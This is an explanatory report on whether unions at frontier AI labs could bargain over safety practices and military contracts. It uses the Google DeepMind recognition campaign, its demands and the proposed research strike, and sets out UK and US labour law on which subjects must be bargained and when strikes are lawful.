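# Should unions at AI labs bargain over safety practices and military use?

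## What would it mean for a union to bargain over safety and military use?

Frontier labs, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI models. Their managers and boards decide how thoroughly to test a model before releasing it, whether to hold it back, and which governments and armed forces may use it. A trade union negotiates with an employer on behalf of workers, usually over pay and conditions. Some lab staff now want a union to negotiate over testing and military use as well.

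Unions are rare in this kind of work. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites American government figures that put union membership at 3.7% in computing and mathematical occupations, against 10% in other industries. In early December 2026, one formal bid for union recognition is under way at a frontier lab. About 1,200 staff at DeepMind's London office expect to vote soon, after Google declined in May to recognise their unions voluntarily (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). No frontier lab has signed a collective agreement, the written result of bargaining between a union and an employer, on safety or military use. People debating whether such an agreement would work therefore rely largely on examples from other industries and on what lab staff have managed without a union.

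### From recognition to a strike

Before it can bargain, a union needs recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or by legal order, that the union negotiates for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. Permission to meet staff in the workplace is an earlier and much smaller step. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported in November that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. This is access under a new law and gives Prospect no right to negotiate.

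Who employs workers matters as much as where they work. In September 2026, roughly 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). These guards have a union, but they work for staffing agencies, which have no control over how a lab tests its models or who buys them.

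When a British employer refuses recognition, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal. Under *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications received from 30 October 2026, the tribunal may order recognition without a vote if more than half the bargaining unit already belong to the union. If it calls a ballot instead, the union needs only a majority of those voting. This route gives the union a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind's management argues that the right covers little else. An employer and a union that agree on recognition voluntarily can choose their own subjects. *Joining a trade union*, a government guide, lists the issues for discussion among the things the two sides must settle.

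Recognition requires an employer to bargain with a union but not to accept its demands. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees most private-sector bargaining in the United States, explains in *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* that employers must bargain in good faith over certain subjects, but that neither side has to agree or make concessions. After a genuine deadlock, the employer may put its last offer into effect. A union at an American lab could therefore win its election, ask for a clause on weapons, and end up with an agreement on pay but not on weapons.

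If bargaining succeeds, the resulting collective agreement can cover everyone in the unit, including people who never joined the union. In the usual American arrangement, if the employer breaks the agreement, the employee or the union files a formal complaint called a grievance. If managers and union officials cannot resolve it, it goes to arbitration, in which a neutral outsider holds a hearing and issues a binding decision, as the American Arbitration Association's *Labor Arbitration Explained* describes. In a grievance case, the arbitrator interprets the existing agreement and does not decide what a new one should contain, so a union that failed to win a safety clause in bargaining could not use a grievance to obtain one.

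Strikes are the main form of pressure when negotiation fails. British unions must first win a ballot of the members involved. They may also call for milder measures, such as refusing overtime, which the government's guide *Taking part in industrial action and strikes* classes as "action short of a strike". The DeepMind campaign has raised the idea of a research strike, in which participants would refuse to work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Nolan (2026) attributes this plan to the Communication Workers Union in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Whether a strike is lawful can depend on its purpose. In the United States, the NLRB lists strikes over issues unrelated to employment terms among its examples of illegal union conduct.

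### Whose safety, and which military uses

"Safety" has two meanings in this debate that are easy to confuse. Workplace safety covers injuries, exhaustion, dangerous equipment and other risks to employees. AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing harm to the public or to humanity, for example from a model that helps someone attack a power grid, or one that its developers can no longer control. A lab's safety commitments, its published promises to test, limit, delay or disclose something about its models, are almost entirely about this second kind. The NLRB lists "safety practices" alongside wages, vacation time and insurance as subjects over which employers must bargain, so the phrase most naturally means workplace safety.

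The ambiguity affects the argument for unions as well as the law. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases much of its case on unions' record of making other industries safer. One commenter replied that workers commonly act to improve their own conditions but much less often to reduce harms to others, such as air pollution. This objection seems fair. A miner who demands better ventilation breathes the mine's air, whereas an engineer at a lab faces roughly the same danger from a badly tested model as everybody else. The record of mining unions is therefore weak evidence of what the engineer would strike for. The two meanings sometimes overlap. For example, a rule that gives testers enough time before each release would protect them from overwork and probably help them catch more faults.

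Military use is a separate concern. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over its current military contracts, not over speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. An anonymous DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that they thought staff in the United States worry more about existential risk than about contracts with war departments. If that impression is right, a union could have strong support for one cause and hardly any for the other, even among people who all describe themselves as worried about AI.

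Military uses also vary widely. A defence ministry may use a model for ordinary office work, such as drafting letters or planning repairs. It may use one for intelligence analysis, where the model sorts drone footage or summarises intercepted messages and people decide how to respond. In targeting, the model proposes or ranks targets and a person approves the strike. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target with no further human approval.

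The boundaries between these uses are unclear. A summary of who visits a house is intelligence analysis, but it becomes part of targeting if someone uses it to choose the house as a target. Human approval can also become a formality if an officer has only seconds to give it. Liguori raised this kind of concern when she said that DeepMind's contracts lacked the necessary human oversight of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

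Contracts can leave the degree of military involvement open. In late April 2026, Google agreed that the US Department of Defense could use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan cites critics who fear that this could allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The phrase also covers office work. A union that wanted to forbid "weapons work" would therefore have to specify which uses it meant, and would need a way to learn what the customer was doing on a network that outsiders cannot see.

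### Four powers a union might seek

"Bargaining over safety and military use" could mean anything from a right to read documents to a right to cancel contracts. This section separates four powers, ordered from weakest to strongest. The example clauses are invented, and no lab has agreed to them.

1. Information and consultation: "The company will show union representatives its safety test results and any proposed military contract thirty days before release or signature, and will answer their questions in writing."
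2. An individual right to refuse: "No employee will lose pay, position or employment for declining a project on moral grounds."
3. A joint or independent oversight body: "A panel with equal numbers of staff and managers, and a chair from outside the company, will review each major release and each military contract and publish its findings."
4. A collective veto: "The company will not sign or renew a military contract unless a majority of the bargaining unit approves it in a ballot."

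With the first power, a right to information, management still makes every decision, but it has to keep the union informed. British employers must already give unions some information for bargaining. The government's guide *Working with trade unions* gives financial examples, such as pay structures, profits and liabilities, so including test results and draft contracts would extend the requirement considerably.

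The right to refuse protects the worker who uses it, but the lab can give the task to a willing colleague, so the project continues unless so many people refuse at once that nobody suitable remains. The right is also harder to define at an AI lab than at an arms factory. Someone who improves a general-purpose model contributes to all its uses, peaceful or military, and may have no separate military project to decline. DeepMind staff are asking for this right and for an independent ethics oversight body, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

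An ethics board's strength would depend on its powers and its members. A panel that only publishes its opinion is a form of consultation, while one that can block a release holds a veto, though staff would share that veto with managers or outsiders. On a joint body, employees vote on the lab's decisions. A fully independent body might include no employees, and the union's contribution would end once it had persuaded the company to create the body.

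A veto over military contracts, or weapons veto, differs from both a strike and a panel. Strikers make a decision expensive, but management can still go ahead with it. Under a veto clause, management would promise not to sign a military contract without the staff's consent, so signing one anyway would breach its agreement with the union. A similar clause could cover the release of new models, which would give the staff a veto over safety decisions.

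An argument that supports one of these powers may not support another. The claim that nobody should have to build what they believe to be wrong is a good argument for a right to refuse. It cannot justify a veto, because it gives an engineer no authority over a colleague who sees nothing wrong with the work. The claim that staff understand the models better than anyone else supports giving them information, and perhaps seats on a panel. It gives much weaker support to a power to decide whether an army should have a given capability, because that decision depends on foreign policy and the ethics of war, about which machine learning researchers have no special knowledge.

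Supporters of bargaining say that staff learn of a dangerous test result or a troubling contract before outsiders do, and that researchers are scarce enough to put pressure on a lab in ways that campaigners cannot. They expect a signed agreement to bind a lab more firmly than a safety commitment that the lab published and can withdraw on its own. *Unions for AI safety?* adds that a union with members at several labs could slow them all down together, which would reduce racing, or developing AI faster than is safe in order to stay ahead of competitors.

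Opponents reply that many staff hold shares or options in their employer, and so stand to gain from faster development, and that nobody elected these employees to overrule a government. They expect a union to put its members' jobs ahead of the public's safety when the two conflict. They also warn that collective action could change who works at which lab, for instance if recruiters began to screen out the most safety-minded applicants.

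The objection about elections applies most strongly to a ballot that cancels a defence contract, and hardly applies to one engineer who declines a task. The worry about equity concerns how staff would vote on a panel or in a ballot, so it is no reason to deny them a right to refuse. But recruiters could screen out people likely to use even that modest right.

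## What have Google DeepMind staff asked for, and how far have they got?

DeepMind's staff began to organise after Google dropped a public promise about weapons. It was the second such promise that the company had made.

### The promises

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London start-up, in January 2014. Press reports of the sale said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder who still runs the lab, later said in interviews that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses. Google never published the terms or named the board's members, so outsiders cannot tell how binding the restriction was or whether the board ever turned anything down. The restriction would also be hard to apply today, because Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023, and the combined lab builds Gemini, which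 Google sells to all kinds of customers.

Google made the second promise publicly, after thousands of its employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published a pledge, which Nolan describes as a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But when Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the pledge, he said the company would go on working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

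Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. In a blog post that month, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google needed nobody's consent to drop the pledge, although some staff had taken the job partly because of it. One of them told the magazine WIRED that the company used to make "a big deal about the principles, the red lines". Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting, dates the start of the union drive to the pledge's removal.

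### From a few hundred supporters to a legal application

By April 2025 around 300 of DeepMind's London staff wanted to unionise with the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to a Financial Times report relayed in Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind UK Team Reportedly Seeks to Unionize*. They objected that Google had dropped the pledge and was working with the Israeli military, including on a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract. At least five people had already resigned.

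Two organisers told Steinhorn in late 2026 that much of the impetus came from Israel's use of the technology in Gaza, though one had joined out of a broader worry about AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. The organisers remain anonymous, and they drew some inspiration from a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no public leaders. Anonymity gives them some protection from retaliation, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how typical they are of their colleagues.

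The CWU had tried to win recognition at Google before, with Unite, a larger general union. That campaign covered all of Google's British staff and had more familiar causes. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay and disciplinary procedures. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and did not mention weapons. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records that the two unions took a case about Google UK to the tribunal, which published its decisions that November. The case did not lead to recognition. In May 2026 a DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

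The DeepMind drive became a formal bid in the spring of 2026. In April the CWU's members at the lab voted to seek recognition, with 98% in favour. At the time, the press was reporting that Google would soon sign a deal with the US Department of Defense, which it did later that month. On 5 May the CWU and Unite wrote to management asking for joint recognition, and gave the company ten working days to agree or enter talks. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* quotes the letter's closing lines, in which John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, hoped that "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary".

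Google replied on 19 May, the last of the ten days. It declined to recognise the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, the state-funded service that helps employers and unions settle disputes. A spokesperson called this "a standard next step" (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). Under British rules, the offer opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend by agreement, delaying any application to the tribunal. The Communication Workers Union still welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months".

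The talks produced no agreement. Press reports in July described a poor first meeting, and by the autumn, according to Bot Mutiny, staff felt after a series of meetings that management did not take their demands seriously. Chadfield complained that DeepMind's leaders had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, replied that the company had consistently listened to employees who wanted a union and those who opposed one, and had consistently acted in good faith.

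Nobody outside the meetings can say which account is right, and the two may be compatible. Companies commonly send labour relations specialists to talks about recognition, and these specialists would have had no authority over the issues organisers had come to discuss, Gaza and the Pentagon.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, asking it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result would bind the company. In an email to all of DeepMind's UK staff the same day, the organisers urged them to vote and said the campaign wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". Steinhorn, writing on 1 December, expected the vote soon but gave no date.

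### Who voted, and who would be covered

In April, DeepMind staff who had already joined the CWU voted on whether their union should ask for recognition. Colleagues who had not joined had no vote. Many readers will have the mistaken impression that DeepMind's staff have already chosen a union. Gizmodo's headline was *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*, and Stan was still writing in November that DeepMind researchers had "voted to unionise" in April.

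Google's spokesperson told Nolan in May that "there has been no vote to unionize". This correction was fair, because Google had turned down a request from two unions, as British law allows, before any staff election took place. A company that refused to accept the result of such an election would be open to a serious complaint.

The 98% vote is therefore weak evidence of what DeepMind's staff want. People who join a union during a recognition campaign mostly do so because they support recognition, so a lopsided result was close to certain. The union's statements give the percentage but not the number of voters. If the 300 or so supporters of April 2025 had all been members and had all voted, 98% would be 294 people, less than a third of a workforce of 1,000. The true number may well be higher, since the CWU reported in May that "unprecedented numbers" had joined in recent months. Nobody has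 published a count of the opponents Google says it has heard from, either.

Reports also differ on how many people the union would represent. In May, Nolan gave the number as around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, Computer Weekly as at least 1,000, and the Communication Workers Union as over 1,000. WIRED reported that the November application covers roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles". Steinhorn writes that the union would represent everyone in a 1,200-person office if it won.

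Some of the difference is probably rounding, but the figures may also describe different groups, with some counting the London office and others the bargaining unit. If the application covers only product-focused roles, as WIRED reported, some people in the London office would fall outside the unit and have no vote. The larger totals in circulation cover the whole of the UK, where DeepMind had about 2,000 staff in 2025 and Google has about 7,000, including DeepMind's.

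The bargaining unit could still change. If an employer disputes the unit a union has proposed, the Central Arbitration Committee decides whether it is appropriate, mainly by considering whether it is compatible with effective management. A union that would easily win a ballot of 1,000 people at DeepMind could lose a ballot of 7,000 Google employees, many of whom sell advertising or maintain software and may have given little thought to military AI.

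### The demands

Staff have put forward five main demands, and they differ a good deal in how much power they would take from management.

The most ambitious demand is an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes it from the CWU's statement of 5 May, and WIRED reported in November that staff still intended to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with both. Of the four powers that a union might seek, this comes closest to a weapons veto. It goes further in that it would exclude both customers even from contracts that staff thought harmless, which a veto clause would let them approve.

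Staff also want Google to restore the pledge it removed in 2025. According to AI Directory, the letter to management asked Google to commit not to develop weapons or take on contracts that harm people or enable surveillance. Writing the pledge into a collective agreement would give staff something like a veto over weapons work, because changing it would require the union's consent, whereas management could delete a pledge that was only on the website.

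The campaign usually presents these two demands together, but a company could meet the second without meeting the first. The 2018 pledge covered weapons and surveillance, and Google said at the time that its other military work would continue. If Google restored the pledge, a defence ministry could still use Gemini for correspondence or payroll. At least some campaigners would not accept that. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that leadership had repeatedly described the lab's work as used only for administrative purposes, and objected that even this was "helping make genocide cheaper, faster and more efficient". Someone with that view would want Google to stop supplying the military altogether, while a colleague who objects only to autonomous weapons might be satisfied with the old pledge. A union that had to settle for one demand or the other could therefore find its members divided.

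The demand for an independent ethics oversight body corresponds to the third power, a joint or independent panel. The published versions of the demand do not specify who would sit on the body or whether it could block anything. Those details matter especially at DeepMind because Google agreed to an ethics board in 2014 and the public never learned what it did. A second board with unnamed members and no duty to publish would be hard to tell apart from the first. One DeepMind researcher described a more direct role for staff, telling Nolan that they might seek "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

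The fourth demand is an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, which matches the second power almost word for word. The organisers told Steinhorn that they want the collective agreement to include this right, especially for work on technology that would let armed forces automate killing without restraint or let governments conduct surveillance. This is the most modest of the ethical demands and probably the easiest for Google to grant, since the company would keep its contracts.

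Staff's last demand is for a say in how AI is used when it affects their own jobs, as AI Directory reports, citing The Verge. Redundancies caused by automation are the obvious example. A right to be consulted before such redundancies would be a form of the first power, information and consultation. A guarantee against them would fall outside all four powers, because it is a promise of job security, which unions have long sought in other industries. The organisers told Steinhorn that researchers should unionise before companies start to claim that AI can replace researchers too.

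None of the five demands mentions testing a model before release, delaying a dangerous one or publishing evaluation results. An ethics body might take up such matters if its remit were wide enough, and the organisers' email of 12 November did ask for a say in how AI is developed. But the campaign has been about armies and surveillance from the beginning. It is a fairly direct test of whether lab staff will organise over military use, though so far it provides very little evidence on whether they would do the same to hold a lab to its safety commitments.

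### The research strike

The campaign has raised the possibility of a research strike. Participants would stop doing any work they expected to improve core products significantly, such as developing a better training method for Gemini, but would continue with less important tasks.

Accounts differ on how firm the plan for research strikes was. Nolan, citing the CWU, wrote that the wider campaign "includes" them. Computer Weekly wrote that DeepMind staff around the world were "considering" them, which seems more accurate. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned, told Steinhorn in late 2026 that she was not saying a strike was close.

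A research strike suits this workforce in some ways. It would leave Gemini running, so the public might notice nothing, whereas a full walkout would threaten services people use every day and the strikers would lose their pay. Google would suffer later, if its next model turned out weaker than its competitors'. Staff could also keep their jobs and stay in touch with colleagues they hoped to persuade.

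A research strike would be difficult to run, however. Researchers cannot always tell in advance which experiment will lead to a significant improvement, so each participant would have to decide what to withhold, and managers would struggle to distinguish a striker from a colleague whose work was going badly. This might protect individuals, but it would weaken the strike, since Google has to know that staff are withholding work before the strike can push it to bargain. Declaring the strike openly would solve that problem but expose the participants, and British employers may withhold pay from staff who do only part of their job.

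British law requires a ballot before industrial action, and the April vote would not count as one because it was only about recognition. A lawful ballot in London would cover only the British members, but DeepMind has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, and those outside Britain are subject to other countries' laws.

### What the ballot would settle

The coming vote will be the first open to the whole bargaining unit, including people who do not want a union. Steinhorn reports that the organisers hope more than half will vote. Only votes cast count, so on her figure of 1,200 staff, the union could win with 301 votes on a turnout of 601. It would then bargain for everyone with the active support of about a quarter of them. That win would be legally valid but would not worry management much. A research strike needs many willing participants, and managers would doubt that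 the union could find them if three-quarters of the unit had voted no or not voted at all. Turnout may therefore matter nearly as much to the campaign as the result.

Google has not conceded any of the military demands. In April a spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, defended its national security work and said the company still held that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That is looser than the 2018 pledge, since it would allow Google to help build weapons with appropriate human oversight. The employees who spoke to Steinhorn said that management had first argued that unions were undemocratic, but had lately been "timid" about opposing the union drive, especially since Liguori's public resignation.

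The organisers hope that staff at the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their method if it works. A win would make DeepMind the first frontier lab with a recognised union. Recognition alone would not oblige Google to discuss the contracts that started the campaign. In May the company described the unions' request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday".

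## Does the law let a union bargain over these matters?

Google's phrase "pay, hours and holiday" comes almost word for word from a British statute, which sets the minimum that an employer must discuss after a tribunal orders it to recognise a union. British staff can lawfully strike over more subjects than these three. American law requires bargaining over more subjects than British law does, though probably not over the choice of customers or products. In both countries, a demand about what staff have to do is much more likely to succeed than one about what the company may sell.

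### What a British employer must negotiate

The rules on compulsory recognition are in Schedule A1 to the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*. For this purpose, paragraph 3 defines collective bargaining as negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays". If the employer and the union agree on other subjects, those count instead, whether the agreement comes before or after the tribunal declares the union recognised.

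Parliament chose the short list deliberately. Section 178 of the same Act defines collective bargaining more broadly, to include discipline, the duties of employment and the allocation of work. The bill that created Schedule A1 at first used that definition, but the government replaced it in committee. The minister in charge, Michael Wills, called the three subjects a "minimalist selection". He expected both sides to find the list restrictive and agree on a broader one. For example, an employer might accept bargaining over pensions if the union gave way on time off for union duties.

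Judges have read "pay, hours and holidays" broadly. In the Court of Appeal case *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), Jet2 had recognised the pilots' union only because the tribunal ordered it to. The union proposed a detailed system for drawing up rosters, with a joint committee of managers and union representatives to monitor it. Jet2 refused to discuss most of the proposal, arguing that the statute covered only core entitlements that an individual pilot could enforce. Lord Justice Underhill held that a proposal need only relate to pay, hours or holidays in the ordinary sense of the words, so Jet2 had to negotiate over the joint committee and how far ahead it published rosters. He accepted that some connections would be too remote to count. Jet2 remained free to reject any proposal that it thought would damage the business.

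According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management now argues that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. Management is mostly right about what the law compels it to negotiate. Even on Underhill's reading, a ban on weapons contracts has no obvious connection to anyone's pay, hours or holidays. A general right to decline projects concerns duties, which Parliament removed from the list of compulsory bargaining subjects.

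The argument is weaker where ethics and pay overlap. Underhill gave performance-related pay as an example of an entitlement that depends on an evaluation process, and he saw no reason to exclude unions from negotiating such processes. A union could therefore ask that declining a military project not lower an engineer's performance rating and bonus, and Google would probably have to discuss it. Shares make up a large part of many lab employees' pay, but it is less clear whether a union could bargain over them. Jet2 argued that a share scheme was not "pay", and the Court of Appeal did not decide the point.

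Management's argument is wrong about what the two sides may discuss. Nothing in Schedule A1 prevents Google from agreeing to bargain over military contracts, safety testing or anything else. But being free to widen the scope gives Google no reason to do so. Wills assumed that employers would also dislike the short list of pay, hours and holidays, but a company that wants to keep its contracts out of bargaining has good reason to like it. If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, the tribunal can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce, but only for those three subjects.

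### Whether a promise would bind the company

If Google did agree to a clause on weapons, it would not automatically be legally enforceable. Under section 179 of the 1992 Act, courts presume that the parties to a collective agreement did not intend it to be a legally enforceable contract unless the agreement is in writing and states that they did. Few British agreements include such a statement. Without one, the union could protest or strike if Google broke its promise, but it could not sue.

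A term in a collective agreement can also become part of each employee's own contract, if it suits that purpose. The Jet2 judgment discusses *Malone v British Airways* (2010), in which cabin crew tried to enforce an agreed minimum number of crew on each flight. The judges worried that enforcing the minimum would let one or two employees ground an aircraft. They concluded that the airline had made the promise to its crew as a body and that it was "binding only in honour". A court would probably treat a ban on weapons contracts in the same way, because otherwise a single engineer could sue to stop a defence deal. But a right to decline a project fits easily into an employment contract, because it belongs to one person and concerns that person's work. If Google punished an engineer for using that right, the engineer could sue.

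American agreements are easier to enforce than British ones. Under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, a union can sue in federal court over a broken agreement, though most agreements send disputes to arbitration first. An American union would therefore find it harder to get a weapons clause into the talks than a British union would if Google agreed to discuss one, but easier to enforce the clause once it was agreed.

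### When a British strike is lawful

A union that calls a strike persuades people to break their employment contracts, and an employer could ordinarily sue it for that. Parliament has given unions immunity, but only for industrial action taken in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute, as Oxford University Press' *Additional chapter* on trade unions explains. If the immunity doesn't apply, a judge can stop the strike by injunction, often within days, and the union may owe damages.

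Section 244 of the 1992 Act defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain subjects, including terms and conditions, dismissal, the allocation of work, discipline, and the machinery for negotiating over any of these. This is essentially the long list that Parliament kept out of Schedule A1. DeepMind staff could therefore strike over the allocation of work even though Google need not discuss it. They could also strike to make Google negotiate about it, since the machinery for negotiation is on the list. A union can thus try to widen the scope of bargaining against the employer's wishes, but only to include other employment matters.

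Customers and the uses of a product are not on the list. A dispute may concern events abroad, but only if its outcome is likely to affect the strikers themselves in one of the listed ways. A London engineer's objection to the use of Google's technology in Gaza does not meet that condition alone, but it probably does if her manager has assigned her to the project.

The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn* (1977), in which a union of BBC staff planned to stop the FA Cup final being broadcast to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction because the union objected to where the BBC was broadcasting, not to its members' terms of employment. Lord Denning added that the decision might have been different if the union had first asked for a contractual term allowing its members to refuse to work on such broadcasts, and the BBC had said no.

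Denning's remark is the best authority for recasting an ethical demand as a working condition, but it is risky to rely on because it was an aside and he was applying an older definition that required only a connection with employment. In 1982 Lord Cross said in the House of Lords that a union could not turn another kind of dispute into an employment dispute merely by insisting that the employer write its demands into contracts. That same year, Parliament narrowed the definition to disputes that relate "wholly or mainly" to employment matters. The Court of Appeal applied the new wording in 1983 to telephone engineers who had refused to connect Mercury, a private competitor of British Telecom. The engineers said they feared for their jobs, but the judges found that they mainly opposed the government's policy of opening the market. The judges reached this finding partly because the engineers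 had not relied on their own job security agreement.

A political motive does not necessarily make a strike unlawful. In September 1998 a judge blocked strikes by the public service union Unison at a London hospital trust, finding that they had a "wholly political flavour". On appeal, the Court of Appeal was less concerned about the politics but still ruled against Unison, because the union wanted guarantees about the terms that a future private employer would offer, partly to people not yet hired. In 2003, by contrast, the House of Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a genuine trade dispute about what their employer could require of them. Engineers who refused a particular military assignment would be in much the same position as the teachers, while engineers who wanted Google to give up a customer would be closer to the BBC staff.

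### Ballots and access to the workplace

The Employment Rights Act 2025 has made both recognition and strikes easier to win. A union now needs only a majority of the votes cast in a recognition ballot. Until 6 April 2026, it also needed the support of at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit, according to the government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). At DeepMind, that would have meant 480 votes out of 1,200. A union also no longer has to show at the outset that most of the unit would be likely to support it. It still needs 10% of the unit as members before the tribunal will accept its application, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, although ministers can now lower that figure to as little as 2%.

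A lawful strike needs a separate ballot, with stricter rules:

1. The union gives the employer at least seven days' notice before the ballot opens. Irwin Mitchell's *Navigating Trade Union reform* (2026) lists what the notice must contain, including the opening date, the categories of employee affected and the number in each.
2. The members whom the union expects to call out then vote. Until this year they had to do so by post. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026) records that electronic and workplace voting began on 25 August.
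3. The union wins if most votes are in favour and at least half of those entitled to vote have done so.
4. The union gives ten days' notice of the action itself, down from fourteen, as Mills & Reeve's *Employment Rights Bill overview of trade unions and industrial action measures* explains.
5. The result remains valid for twelve months, twice as long as before. After that, the union has to ballot again.

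The turnout rule could matter a lot at DeepMind. If the unions balloted 500 members there, 126 votes in favour would be enough on a turnout of 250, but 240 votes in favour and none against would fail because turnout would be below 50%. The government has promised to repeal the rule but has not yet done so. Mahmood (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule*, that ministers first want to see how online voting affects participation.

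Staff who strike lawfully used to lose their automatic protection against dismissal after twelve weeks. Burges Salmon's *ERA reforms in depth industrial action* notes that it now lasts as long as the strike. The government also planned to protect strikers from penalties short of dismissal, and its April timetable, *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), scheduled that change for October. These protections depend on the union's immunity, so they would be of little use to someone who joined a strike over a matter outside section 244.

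The 2025 Act also created the right of access under which Google let the Prospect union into its offices. The right applies to employers with at least 21 workers and covers online contact as well as visits. CMS's *Trade union access rights* explains that a union needs neither recognition nor a minimum level of support to use it. If the employer refuses, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee for an order, and Stan reports that employers who keep refusing face fines of up to £500,000. A union may not use its access to organise industrial action, according to HSF Kramer (2026). A Prospect official could therefore use a visit to King's Cross to tell engineers why they should join, but not to plan a research strike.

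A Google spokesperson told Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, that the company had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" and wanted to preserve "direct dialogue" with staff. The deal is therefore poor evidence that Google has become more willing to bargain. Prospect hopes eventually to win recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. If it had to rely on a tribunal order, the order would certainly cover pay and would probably cover flexible working, because that relates to hours. It would not cover most decisions about introducing AI.

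### What American law requires

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which American lawyers call mandatory subjects. Either side may also raise other lawful subjects, called permissive subjects, but neither may hold up an agreement or strike over them.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained with its union before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that employers had no such duty over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as what to invest in. Later courts have relied heavily on his opinion.

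In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after an argument over fees and dismissed its 35 workers there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract, even though this cost the workers their jobs. Bargaining over such decisions is compulsory only if its benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The Court also listed "product type and design" among the decisions that affect employment too indirectly to require bargaining.

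Both judgments go against a union that wants to control what a lab does with its models. Whether a model is ready for release looks like a question of product design. Taking on a defence ministry as a customer, unlike dropping a nursing home, usually threatens nobody's job, so the case for compulsory bargaining is even weaker. But the Court also held in 1981 that the employer must bargain over the effects of its decision on staff. If a lab took a classified contract, a recognised union could insist on discussing who would move to the project, whether they would need security clearance, and what would happen to anyone who failed to get it.

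Some lab staff could not join the bargaining unit. The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. This could cover some research leads, depending on their actual authority. The courts also exclude managerial employees, who make or carry out company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court put the university's professors in that category because they effectively decided what it taught, whom it admitted and how it graded. If a joint oversight body gave a lab's researchers real authority over releases and contracts, the lab could later argue that they were managers with no right to a union.

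American employees have some protection without a recognised union. Section 7 of the Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which generally means employees acting together over their working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven non-union workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Staff who jointly complain that managers have put them on weapons work without warning have a fair claim to this protection. If they complain only that Google sells to the Pentagon, the connection to their own working conditions is much weaker, and the Court has said that at some point it becomes too weak. A research strike would be especially risky in the United States because a lab could dismiss the strikers. The NLRB and the courts generally do not protect employees who stay at work and on the payroll while refusing part of the job.

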